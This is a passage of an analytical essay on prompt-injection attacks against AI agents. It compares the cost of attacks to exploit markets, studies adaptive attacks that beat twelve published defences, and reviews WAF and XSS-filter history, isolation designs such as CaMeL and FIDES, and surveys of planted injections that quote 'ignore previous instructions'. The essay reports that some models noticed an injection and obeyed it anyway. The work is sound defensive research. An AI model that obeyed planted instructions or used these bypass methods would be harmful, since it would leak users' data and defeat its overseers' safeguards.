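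A buyer can still spread that cost over many victims. Computer Weekly's *Zero-day in Android phone chips under active attack* describes Coruna, a kit with five complete attacks on iPhones. Google found a spyware company's customer using it in watering-hole attacks, in which the attacker compromises a website that the intended victims visit. Software updates limit this reuse. ForkLog reports that faster updates from Apple and Google have shortened the useful life of exploits, so attackers have to pay to find new ones more often. But not everybody installs updates, and Trend Micro found criminals selling exploits for months or years after a fix came out. Buyers typically offered $2,000 for one of these, compared with more than $10,000 for a zero-day.

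### Twelve defenses against adaptive attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested twelve published language model defenses against attackers who put serious effort into beating them. Some of the defenses protect against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, usually against a fixed list of old attacks or an automated attack not designed for the defense.

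The twelve defenses work in four ways:

- Three change the model's instructions. Spotlighting marks the outside text, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after it, and RPO adds wording chosen to resist jailbreaks.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are detectors that screen text for attacks.
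- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a test that the attacker is not supposed to know about. MELON, for example, runs the agent again with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action both times, the outside text probably caused it.

Nasr and colleagues used four attack methods. The three automated ones repeatedly propose a text, score how close it came to success, and use the score to write a better one.

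| Method | What the attacker needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating changes from the model's internals | Full access to the model | 96% against RPO, the only defense tested this way |
| Training a second model to attack | The defended model's answers, sometimes with its word probabilities, and a model to train | 98–100% against three defenses, and a bypass of Data Sentinel in every case |
| Automated search with a second model | The defended system's answers, plus any detector's confidence scores | 71–99% against eight defenses |
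| Human contestants | A text box and a view of the agent's actions | At least one success in every challenge |

For the automated search, the percentage is the share of attacked scenarios in which it found a working attack within 800 queries. A query is one run of the defended system with a new version of the attack. The search used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks involving email, travel and workplace chat. In the table, the results for MetaSecAlign are for its own model, and those for the other seven defenses are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

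AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2 percent against MetaSecAlign, but the adaptive search succeeded in 96 percent of scenarios. Keeping MELON's design secret did not help much. The search beat it 76 percent of the time against Meta's Llama 3.3 when the attacker did not know the design, and 95 percent of the time when the attacker did.

More than 500 people took part in the human contest, which had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, including $8,000 for the winner. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against prompt sandwiching. Contestants and the automated search both attempted 29 scenarios. As a group, the contestants succeeded in all 29, while the search succeeded in 69 percent. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75 percent, and two others did worse than the search. The group's advantage came partly from having hundreds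 of people try different ideas.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how much breaking it would cost. They argue that a defense should not count as truly secure if an attacker can beat it with a day of rented computing. By Herley's reasoning, the same defense could still be worthwhile if the attacker had to rent another day for each victim. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. They left out systems that plan an agent's actions before it reads any outside text, because in most of their scenarios an injection could not change the plan.

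### What a successful injection costs

The number of queries roughly measures the effort needed to find a working attack. The first two columns below come from Nasr and colleagues. Their median leaves out scenarios that the search never broke, so it understates that effort. The last column is a rough estimate that adds 800 queries for each unbroken scenario and treats the median as the average.

| Model and defense | Scenarios broken | Median queries to first success | Estimated queries per success, counting failures |
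|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 100% | 13 | 13 |
| With Spotlighting | 99% | 14 | 22 |
| With PIGuard | 71% | 46 | 370 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini alone | 75% | 58 | 320 |
| With Spotlighting | 47% | 73.5 | 980 |
| With MELON | 71% | 110 | 440 |

The number of queries needed for a successful attack depended on both the model and the defense. Without any added defense, GPT-5 Mini took about 25 times as many queries as Gemini, and Spotlighting roughly tripled the number for GPT-5 Mini. PIGuard made Gemini much harder to attack, but the agent then completed only 39 percent of its ordinary tasks, down from 74 percent.

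Even the highest of these costs is small in dollars. Assuming a query costs ten cents, including the model that writes the attacks, a success costs $1.30 at the bottom of the range and $98 at the top. The top figure may be too high, since the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries and an attacker could give up sooner. The ten cents leaves out the skilled work of building the search program, which an attacker does only once.

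We can estimate human labor similarly from the contest results. Against GPT-5 Mini on a low reasoning setting with Spotlighting, 0.4 percent of submissions succeeded, or one in 250. At three minutes per submission, one success would take an average of 12.5 hours of work, which costs $250 at $20 an hour. Skilled attackers would need less time, because the success rate includes submissions from beginners and from people who submitted the same text repeatedly. In the larger Gray Swan competition that Dziemian and colleagues described, each success took an average of 31 attempts.

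Newer models can be considerably harder to attack. Judging by the comparison on Schneier's blog, an attacker who moved to a new case after fifteen failures would need up to 750 attempts per success against Claude Opus 5, but no more than 75 against GPT-5.6 Sol. However, an attacker who studied Opus 5 for weeks might do better than the test suggests.

These costs matter less when an attacker can reuse an injection. Suppose an attacker spends $250 to find one that works on one assistant in ten, and each success is worth $1. If sending an email costs a hundredth of a cent, the attacker breaks even after about 2,500 emails. To make a campaign of a million emails unprofitable through discovery cost alone, a vendor would have to raise that cost to about $100,000, which is closer to the price of a phone exploit than to any figure from the contest. The calculation assumes that an assistant reads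 every email and that the attacker can earn a dollar from each success, which Herley's work suggests is harder than it sounds.

### OpenAI's claim to raise the cost

OpenAI says its work on hardening the Atlas agent can "continuously raise the cost of exploitation". This is plausible, because when an update stops a known kind of attack, attackers who relied on it have to find a new one. OpenAI's automated attacker also has an advantage over outsiders, because it can see the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to users.

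But OpenAI gives no success rates for its agent before and after an update, and does not estimate how many queries, hours or dollars a new attack takes. Attacks could still be cheap even if the claim is true. Raising the cost of a successful attack from $5 to $50 would be a tenfold improvement, but it would hardly deter someone who wanted the merger documents. The GPT-5.6 Sol results show that attacks on at least one recent OpenAI model remain inexpensive, though they do not test the claim directly because they do not measure the Atlas agent's performance or how much it has improved.

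Automation also reduces the labor an attack requires. Nasr and colleagues based their search on an open-source program and used a commercial model to write the attacks. They noticed no completely new strategies, but the program tried many known ones without human guidance, so it replaced much of a contestant's work. Training a model to attack takes more resources, and Nasr and colleagues started with one that had no safety training, which outsiders may find harder to get. OpenAI notes that its own automated attacker will improve as its models do, and criminals' tools probably will too.

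### Making attackers waste their time

A vendor could also add work that attackers must repeat for every victim. Herley suggests creating phantom targets, such as realistic fake bank accounts, to waste the attacker's effort. A vendor could similarly run fake mailboxes with assistants that appear to follow injected instructions and hand over worthless documents.

Suppose an attacker spends 50 cents checking the contents of each stolen mailbox, and one real mailbox in 100 contains something worth $100. Each mailbox then earns $1 on average, for a profit of 50 cents. If half of the mailboxes are fake, the average falls to 50 cents and the profit disappears. But if a language model can check a mailbox for five cents, the vendor would need 19 fake mailboxes for every real one to eliminate the attacker's profit.

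## Web application firewalls and the exact fix behind them

Fake mailboxes and repeated work make attacks on agents less profitable, but the flaw in the model remains. Website developers are in a better position against SQL injection because they can fix the code that allows it. Many also put a filter called a web application firewall (WAF) in front of their code. They can accept that the WAF misses some attacks as long as somebody fixes the code.

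### One query, written two ways

Suppose an online shop lets customers look up their orders by email address. Its code pastes whatever the visitor types between two quotation marks in a database command:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = 'ana@example.com'`

A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` instead of an address closes the first quotation mark early, so the rest becomes part of the command:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '' OR '1'='1'`

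Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every row, and the shop displays every customer's orders.

A parameterized query has a placeholder where the value belongs:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?`

The database works out the structure of this command first, then compares the visitor's text with the addresses on file. If someone tries the same attack, the database looks for a customer whose email address is `' OR '1'='1` and finds none. The developer doesn't have to anticipate particular attacks, and a customer called O'Brien can type an apostrophe without causing trouble.

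SQL injection first appeared in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, according to David C of the NCSC. He writes that a decade of breaches led to better tools and defaults, and that the flaw is now rare in websites. He gives no figures for this, and the flaw still appears where developers paste text into queries.

### How a firewall scores a request

A simple firewall rule might block any request that contains DROP TABLE, the SQL command for deleting a table. The same rule would stop someone from asking about that command on a programming forum.

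The OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS), a collection of rules that many firewalls use, therefore combines evidence from several rules. As the CRS project's *Anomaly Scoring* explains, the firewall adds up points for the rules that a request matches and blocks the request if the total reaches a threshold. Cloudflare offers its customers the rule set with thresholds of 25, 40 or 60 points, and the default is 40. If every matching rule added five points, it would take five, eight or twelve matches to block a request. Cloudflare warns that file uploads may trigger a block at the strictest setting.

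A separate setting, the paranoia level, determines how many of the rules the firewall uses. It has no direct connection to the threshold, according to the CRS project's *Paranoia Levels*. The security vendor Baffin Bay says the higher of the four levels enable more aggressive rules, which catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms. An operator can therefore trade misses against false alarms by changing either the threshold or the paranoia level.

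### 1,207 ways past the firewall

A firewall can also miss an attack that its rules cover, because it misreads the request. In *WAFFLED*, Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025) looked for requests that a firewall and the website behind it would interpret differently. They took simple attacks that every firewall they tested normally blocked and changed only the formatting around them. With some of these changes, the firewall misread the request, but the website's software still read it correctly and received the attack intact.

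The researchers sent 373,670 requests through five popular firewalls in their default settings and found 1,207 distinct bypasses.

| Format of the request | Bypasses |
|---|---|
| JSON, a common format for exchanging data | 557 |
| Multipart, often used for file uploads | 351 |
| XML, an older data format | 299 |

The bypasses worked against four of the five firewalls, all but Amazon's. The total counts each combination of firewall and website software separately, so it includes the same trick more than once. Akhavani and colleagues sorted the bypasses into 24 types and reported them to the vendors. Google paid a reward, Cloudflare said it was working on a fix, and Microsoft was already replacing the affected rules.

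The researchers also built a program that enforces the official standard for multipart requests. It rejects malformed requests and rewrites the others in a standard form before passing them to the firewall. In a test on 63 of the bypasses, it rejected 55 and rewrote the other eight, which Cloudflare's firewall then blocked.

Filters for prompt injection have a similar weakness that is harder to fix. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) explains that a filter has to be fast, so it usually runs on a less capable model than the one it protects. An attacker can hide an instruction in a puzzle that the larger model can solve and the smaller one can't. No official standard defines the correct reading of an English sentence, so a program can't rewrite every email into a form that both models will interpret the same way.

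### A temporary patch

Red Hat considers web application firewalls useful for covering holes in applications that nobody can properly harden, but at best a safety net for known attacks. These firewalls can also protect a website while its developers repair it. Suppose a shop learns that its order form is open to SQL injection and that a repair will take two weeks. That same day, an administrator can add a firewall rule that allows only digits in the order number field. Security engineers call such a rule a virtual patch.

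Suppose attackers have a 2 percent chance each week of finding a way around the rule. Over two weeks, the chance is about 4 percent. If nobody repairs the form, it reaches 65 percent within a year and more than 99 percent within five years.

The firewall's misses are tolerable here because an exact fix exists and somebody will apply it. An old application that nobody maintains doesn't meet this condition, even behind the same firewall.

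### The filter that browsers gave up

Browser makers once ran a similar filter for every user and then withdrew it. The filter was meant to stop cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker gets a website to include the attacker's script in a page. A visitor's browser then runs the script as if the website had written it, often with access to the visitor's account. In "reflected" XSS, the attacker hides the script in a link, and the website copies that part of the link into the page, as a search page does when it displays the search term.

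Microsoft introduced its XSS filter with Internet Explorer 8 in 2008, according to text/plain's *An Update on the Edge XSS Filter*. Google's Chrome had a filter called XSS Auditor, which looked for parts of a request that reappeared in the page, according to the Chromium Projects' *XSS Auditor*. If it found a suspicious script, it disabled the script or blocked the page. It did not try to stop other kinds of XSS.

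Microsoft removed its filter from Edge in 2018, and Google followed with Chrome 78 in 2019. Google's Thomas Sepez listed five reasons in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (2019):

- Attackers had many ways around it.
- It broke some legitimate websites.
- The browser had no good response once it detected an attack.
- It leaked information from one website to another.
- Those leaks were difficult to fix.

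According to a statement that Sophos quotes, the developers had spent three months reviewing XSS bugs inside Google that triggered the filter, and had found a way past it for every one. Apple's browser engine, WebKit, kept its version longer. Fulgham (2021) proposed dropping it in *Intent to Remove*, writing that the work of maintaining it far outweighed its "small (perhaps nonexistent) benefit".

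Microsoft said in a statement quoted by PortSwigger that newer standards still protected its customers, such as Content Security Policy, which lets a website tell the browser which scripts it may run and has the browser refuse all others. But each website has to set this up, and the security researcher Scott Helme objected that few had done so. Google was developing Trusted Types, which makes browsers treat user input as untrusted. According to Acunetix's *XSS Auditor*, Trusted Types covers only attacks that arise in a page's own scripts, so it did not replace the old filter.

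Users of websites that adopted neither standard lost a default protection, though Google's review suggests it was weak. A filter that misses attacks can do more harm than good if it also breaks legitimate uses and creates new leaks. Some prompt injection detectors already break legitimate uses. But an AI company that withdrew its detector would have no standard like Content Security Policy to recommend in its place.

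### Whether 99 percent is enough

Simon Willison's objection to filters rests on a comparison with SQL injection. In *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI* (2022), he argued that a defense that works 99 percent of the time is no good, because attackers will find the remaining 1 percent. Willison (2025) replied to people who say that no security fix is perfect. He wrote that parameterized queries protect his systems completely, and that if he makes a mistake in applying them, he can fix it and return to 100 percent. If defenses against SQL injection were only 99 percent effective, nothing that relies on SQL databases would be safe.

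His 100 percent applies to a query that a developer has written correctly, and a large website may have some that are wrong. If a site has 1,000 queries and its developers forgot the placeholder in one, attackers will look for that query just as they look for gaps in a filter. But once someone reports it, a developer can add the placeholder, and no injected text will work there again. The developer can also search the code for other queries with the same mistake. An AI company can train its model to resist a reported injection, but it can't list all the other wordings that would succeed.

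Willison's claim that nothing would be safe is harder to test. Databases were a core part of many websites by 2010, and few of those websites had dealt with SQL injection, according to David C. People kept using these websites through years of breaches, but the public's tolerance of the risk doesn't make it tolerable in HSE's terms.

Willison also conceded in 2022 that 95 percent effective defenses may be good enough for some applications. If a user types something malicious and privately gets a strange answer, it hardly matters. He added that some other systems perhaps should not exist until there is a robust solution. His objection is therefore strongest for agents that can cause serious harm with a single mistake.

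### A deputy that is always open to confusion

David C thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous, because language models don't separate instructions from data and prompt injection may never have a similar fix. He prefers to treat prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem, in which an attacker with few privileges tricks a more privileged program into acting for them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to reconsider using a language model if the remaining risk is too high.

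He makes a strong case about today's models, but he does not prove that every future model must have the same flaw. Red Hat describes ASIDE, an attempt to change the model itself. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers. ASIDE transforms those numbers in a fixed way for every token the application marks as data, so the model receives data and instructions in different forms. The model still has to learn from training not to follow instructions in the data, so ASIDE doesn't provide the guarantee that a parameterized query does. Red Hat calls it promising but not yet perfect.

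David C recommends using ordinary software to limit what the system can do, whatever the model decides. He repeats a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A stranger can't read the user's tax return, so under this rule an agent reading a stranger's email can't either.

### Six designs that limit the attacker

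*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an agent on the principle that once it has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little through outside text |
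| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its actions before it reads outside text | Change the contents of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text but has no tools | Falsify the information that the second model extracts |
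| Code, then execute | The model writes a program for the whole task before it reads outside text | Falsify the data that the program handles |
| Context minimization | The software removes the user's words before the model writes its answer | Influence the earlier step, such as a database search |

In David C's recruiting example, a candidate hides a command in a CV. The tool could use map-reduce, in which a separate copy of the model scores each CV and ordinary software ranks the scores. A dishonest candidate could still get a high score, but could not make the tool reject everyone else.

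Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten applications and discuss how each design limits the product, but they don't measure how many tasks it can still complete. Their safest design for a coding agent shows the model only a strictly formatted description of outside code, in which, for example, method names are limited to 30 characters. The agent would therefore lose the explanations and examples that programmers rely on. The researchers conclude that developers can secure agents built for specific applications but still can't secure general-purpose ones.

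### CaMeL

CaMeL, a 2025 system by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, separates planning from reading and also tracks where data comes from. Suppose a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe:

1. A planning model that sees only the user's request writes a short program. The program reads the calendar, formats the schedule and emails it to John Doe.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It passes the calendar text to a second model, which formats it and cannot use tools.
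3. The software attaches tags to each piece of data, which determine how the program may use it.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the tags against a security policy.

A calendar entry with an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger never reaches the planning model. At worst, the entry changes the text of the email to John Doe.

The tags matter when outside text supplies more than the message. If the user asks CaMeL to send the schedule to an address in a client's email, an injection can make the second model return the attacker's address instead. The plan doesn't change, but the schedule goes to the wrong person. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL's tags exist to catch this kind of substitution. A policy could block sending private data to any address taken from an untrusted email, but it would also block genuine addresses.

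CaMeL completes 77 percent of the simulated tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, according to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026). The drop can be much larger for some kinds of work. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on the policy checks halves CaMeL's success on banking tasks.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks secrets. For example, a program might leave a variable unchanged only when an account balance is high. CaMeL marks a variable as secret only if the program changes it, so the unchanged variable stays public even though it reveals that the balance is high. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can also reveal one bit of a secret, and CaMeL's software can retry until the whole secret has leaked. These findings show gaps in CaMeL's guarantee, not real thefts. An attacker who can't reach the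 planning model would struggle to get such a program written.

Their own system has machine-checked proofs that it tracks such flows correctly. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The two successful attacks don't contradict the proofs, which cover how the software enforces a policy, not whether the policy forbids every harmful action.

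Connecting several agents can create another gap. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a database agent, a coordinating agent and an email agent, each protected by CaMeL. The first two treat planted text from the database as untrusted data. But when the coordinator passes the text to the email agent, that agent's planning model reads it directly, so the attacker can change the plan and steal private information.

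### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which labels each piece of data with whether its source is trustworthy and who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result keeps the restrictions on all of its sources. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dee may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both. FIDES uses the labels to enforce rules such as not sending a document to anyone outside its list of readers.

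FIDES hides untrusted text from the planning model but can send a second model a narrow question about it. Suppose the user wants the agent to create a calendar event if any of three emails contains a meeting request. The second model reads the emails and can answer only yes or no. An attacker can make it give the wrong answer but can't use a yes or no to pass a new instruction to the planning model. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the details and the software puts them in the calendar without showing them to the planning model.

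With suitable policies, FIDES rules out forbidden direct transfers of data, but it doesn't stop an attacker from learning something by watching which tools the agent uses. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would block almost every outgoing action after the agent had read anything confidential. Like CaMeL, FIDES can't guarantee an accurate summary.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. After they corrected the benchmark's misjudged cases, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES without its policy checks. With the checks, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed far fewer tasks, even when nobody attacked it.

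| Type of task | Basic agent, no policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 41% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Workplace chat | 93.3% | 47.6% |
| Simple average | 84% | 50% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8 percent more tasks than a basic agent with the same policy checks. That comparison is useful to a company that has already decided to enforce such policies. But FIDES's completion rate is 34 percentage points lower than that of an agent with no protection. A better planning model reduces the gap. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41 percent.

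FIDES fails some tasks by design. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. FIDES blocks these because its policy doesn't allow an untrusted file to determine where money goes.

### Newer systems and their costs

Newer systems still differ greatly in how much usefulness they give up. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that plans before it reads outside text. Without information-flow tracking, the agent completed 53 percent of AgentDojo tasks, and four attacks succeeded. Tracking stopped all 949 attack runs but reduced task completion to 29 percent. Most of the refused plans would have used untrusted text in an action that required trusted data.

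*Sapien* (2026) reports a much smaller loss of one to five tasks out of 97. Its software generates and enforces a policy for each task. The protection is only as good as that policy, and the software sometimes makes wrong assumptions about the data or the workflow when generating it. People make mistakes with policies too. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed the policies for 24 sensitive operations and initially found 18 problems, including missing limits on where data could go. A developer can correct a faulty policy completely, just as they can fix a forgotten placeholder, but only after someone notices the mistake.

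Protection can also cost money. *SPIDES* (2026) applies information-flow control to browser agents and estimates that each task costs $0.37 to $1.42, about twice as much as with an unprotected agent. But *Environment Steering* (2026) reports that controlling data flows raised average task success on AgentDojo by 12.7 percent and reduced successful attacks. One of its other benchmarks puts necessary information and an injection in the same document, so no rule about trusted sources can separate them. The system then has to examine the content, which brings back some of the uncertainty of a filter.

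Perfect security scores on AgentDojo are now weak evidence on their own that a defense works. *APPA* (2026) leaves the benchmark out partly because frontier models now resist its standard injections without any added defense. The stronger evidence for CaMeL and FIDES is that their software rules out certain actions even if an injection fully compromises the model that reads it.

### Which agents have an exact defense

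An exact defense is most practical when the user's request already determines what the agent should do. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the agent had to choose its actions based on what it read. Only 5 percent of office tasks required this, compared with about 43 percent of workplace chat tasks and 44 percent of banking tasks.

An exact defense could stop the attack on the tax documents. The user asks only for a summary of unread emails, so the software can let the agent read the emails and display the result, but not send anything. A planted instruction could then falsify the summary but not forward the documents, provided the application also blocks leaks through images and links. A filter would still be useful against false summaries, and the documents would stay private even when it missed one.

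The same reasoning applies to a support bot with a fixed list of actions, a tool that scores each CV separately, and an assistant that sends a schedule to a person the user has named. A company could rely on a filter that misses some attacks for a few weeks while it rebuilt one of these products, much as a shop relies on a firewall rule while its developers repair a form.

No such fix is coming for general-purpose agents. A user who says "deal with whatever is in my inbox" wants strangers' emails to influence what the agent does. A browser agent often has to read one page before it can choose the next. text/plain's *AI Injection Attacks*, by a Microsoft engineer who works on browser security, considers isolating agents from the user's data and accounts. That would prevent most of the damage, but the agent could no longer book a restaurant, order flowers or email the user's wife a reminder.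 A parameterized query doesn't require this sacrifice, because the shop can still look up every order it could before.

A company can recover some of the lost usefulness by deciding whom to trust. Its email agent could follow instructions from authenticated colleagues and treat everyone else's email only as data. But if an attacker took over a colleague's account, the agent would trust the attacker's emails too.

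## How fast defenders learn from attacks

No defense stops every attack on an agent that acts on whatever arrives in an inbox, so its developer has to rely partly on training and filters that miss some. Imperfect filters in other fields stay useful because their operators keep updating them. For example, when a spammer finds a wording that gets through, recipients report it and the provider blocks it before all the copies have arrived.

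### Catching up with a campaign

Before a filter can learn from an attack, someone has to notice the attack and label it. The operator then updates the filter, by adding a rule or training it on the new example, and delivers the update to users. How much this helps depends on how much of the attack is still to come. Suppose a campaign sends 1,000 emails an hour for 21 hours. The filter misses all of them until the operator updates it, and then stops the rest.

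| Time from first email to update | Emails that get through | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 95% |
| 9 hours | 9,000 | 57% |
| 16 hours | 16,000 | 24% |
| 3 weeks | 21,000 | None |

In every row, the filter starts out equally bad at recognizing the attack, and only the update speed differs. Even the three-week update may help against a later, similar campaign. But if an attacker sends one email to one executive, the attack is over before anyone can learn from it.

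### Twenty-one hours of phishing

Real phishing campaigns last about as long as the one in the table. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) followed attacks on customers of a large financial company for a year. Phishing pages often load images or scripts from the website they imitate, so the company's servers received a request when a victim opened such a page, and the company could often identify the customer. The method covered about 39 percent of the known phishing hostnames aimed at the company.

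The average phishing campaign lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. Anti-phishing services detected it nearly nine hours after the first visit. By then, 63 percent of the customers whose accounts the thieves later misused had already opened the page, so even perfect blocking from that moment could have saved only the other 37 percent. Browser warnings also took time to spread, reducing the attacks' effectiveness to 72 percent of its original level after one hour, 44 percent after two, and below 10 percent after about seven.

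These averages don't show how poorly the defenders' updates worked against the few attacks that did the most harm. The updates worked well against many small attacks, but the largest tenth of attacks accounted for 89 percent of the victims, and some of those attacks stayed online for as long as nine months. Many phishing sites use cloaking, which shows a harmless page to security crawlers and the real one to victims.

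Customers forwarded 68,502 suspicious emails to the company in September 2019 alone, so it had plenty of labels. The labels still needed further processing, because only 4 percent of the emails contained the address of the final phishing page. The rest contained links that redirected to it.

The company could also still prevent the theft after someone had visited the page. About 7.4 percent of the identified visitors later suffered a fraudulent transaction, on average 5.2 days after the visit, though the fastest came within an hour. Oest and colleagues used their data to help secure tens of thousands of accounts. An agent can read an injection and send out the user's documents within a minute, which leaves no time to intervene in the same way.

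### Card fraud and labels that arrive late

Card issuers get more reliable labels than email providers, but they wait longer for them. An issuer often learns that it approved a fraudulent payment only when the cardholder disputes it, which can take weeks because many people first see the charge on a monthly statement. It learns sooner about payments that its software flags, since staff can ask the customer. The last labels to arrive are therefore for the frauds that the software missed, which are the most useful for improving it.

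The delay matters because thieves change their methods, a problem that machine-learning engineers call concept drift. Suppose an issuer retrains its software on June 1. In the last week of May, thieves switched from buying headphones to buying gift cards and made 100 fraudulent purchases. Cardholders have reported 30 of them. The other 70 are labeled honest in the training data, so the software underestimates the risk of gift-card purchases. The issuer could instead train only on payments more than two months old, for which nearly all fraud has been reported, but that data contains no gift-card fraud.

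Issuers can tolerate the delay because chargebacks can undo many of the losses, and because every payment eventually appears on a statement that the cardholder has a reason to check. Users of an email assistant don't receive a monthly list of everything it read, sent and left out.

### Who notices a hijacked agent

Email users can report the spam they see with one click, but the user of a hijacked agent may never see the text that hijacked it. About 87 percent of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were invisible to human visitors. Some were in parts of the page that browsers don't display, and others were hidden in other ways, such as by matching the text color to the background.

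The user might instead notice the effect, such as a chief executive's reply to a resignation letter. But the user may think the agent made an ordinary mistake and never report an attack. A leak is even harder to notice because the original document is still in place.

The model could report some attacks. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models web pages that contained injections and asked for summaries. Closed-source models pointed out the injection in 25 percent of runs, and small open models in 5 percent. An application could send these remarks to the vendor as labels. The labels would have the same bias as an issuer's alerts, because the model is less likely to report an injection that fools it. In six runs, however, the model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway.

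The agent's logs could reveal other suspicious actions, such as an email sent during a task that only required a summary, but someone would still have to find out whether the user wanted the email. Much of the public record of serious flaws so far comes from outside researchers, such as those who reported EchoLeak and ShadowLeak.

### Three searches for planted instructions

Because victims have reported so few attacks, researchers have searched for the planted texts. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as did Khodayari and colleagues. Both published their results in April 2026. In March 2026, Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, described injections its own systems had detected.

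| Search | Where it looked | How it found injections | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Monthly archives of 2–3 billion pages | Known phrases, then Google's Gemini model, then human review | 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, with no totals |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion addresses from October 2025, plus two services that scan the internet for servers | 3,963 known phrases, then manual checks | 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages |
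| Unit 42 | The company's security telemetry | Its own detections | Twelve described cases and an attempt to fool an ad reviewer, with percentages but no total |

Google's 32 percent increase could be from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Google mostly found individual website authors running experiments or playing pranks, and it saw no significant use of the data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

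Khodayari and colleagues likewise found only 13 injections that tried to steal information. Nine asked the model to reveal its developer's instructions, and four asked for other secrets. Another 3,504 told the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. In the summarizing test, which used 100 of the injections, small models obeyed in 4.2 percent of runs and closed-source models in 0.6 percent.

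Unit 42 found more ambitious attempts, including two websites with instructions for visiting agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. A scam advertisement for "military glasses" contained 24 injections, many of them hidden, meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve the page. But Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such injections got a page past a working ad reviewer. It rates severity by what the attacker wanted, so an instruction for an agent to delete its database counts as critical even if no agent would obey it.

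### What the searches miss

Both searches of Common Crawl began with phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so they could easily miss an injection written like ordinary work, such as OpenAI's restructuring email. In the data from Khodayari and colleagues, 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of the injections. A search for fixed phrases naturally finds texts that repeat them, so this figure is weak evidence that a filter trained on a few templates would catch most injections.

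A web archive is also more likely to capture pages that stay online. If a crawler visits an address once a month, a page that exists for 21 hours has about a 3 percent chance of being online during a visit. The injections that the crawler found were long-lived. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier, 66 percent already contained an injection then. That is consistent with site owners wanting to keep bots away, but it is little evidence of how long a thief would leave an injection in place. Common Crawl also has no private email and very little social media, and it can miss injections that attackers use cloaking to show only to agents.

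Unit 42's telemetry doesn't depend on a public archive, but it includes only what the company's systems recognize. Visible text made up 38 percent of the delivery methods it recorded, whereas Khodayari and colleagues confirmed that fewer than 2 percent of the injections they found were visible. The samples differ so much that neither search can establish how common injections are.

The security company Forcepoint drew a more worrying conclusion than Google from similar evidence. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint also searched for known phrases and found the same templates on several domains. Forcepoint took this as a sign of organized tools. One text seemed designed to test which AI systems were vulnerable before a more serious attack. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

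Later reports describe attacks that a search of web pages would not find. In March 2026, Mandiant responded to break-ins by a criminal group that used prompt injection against coding assistants and AI security scanners, according to *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Help Net Security, 2026). In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents this way.

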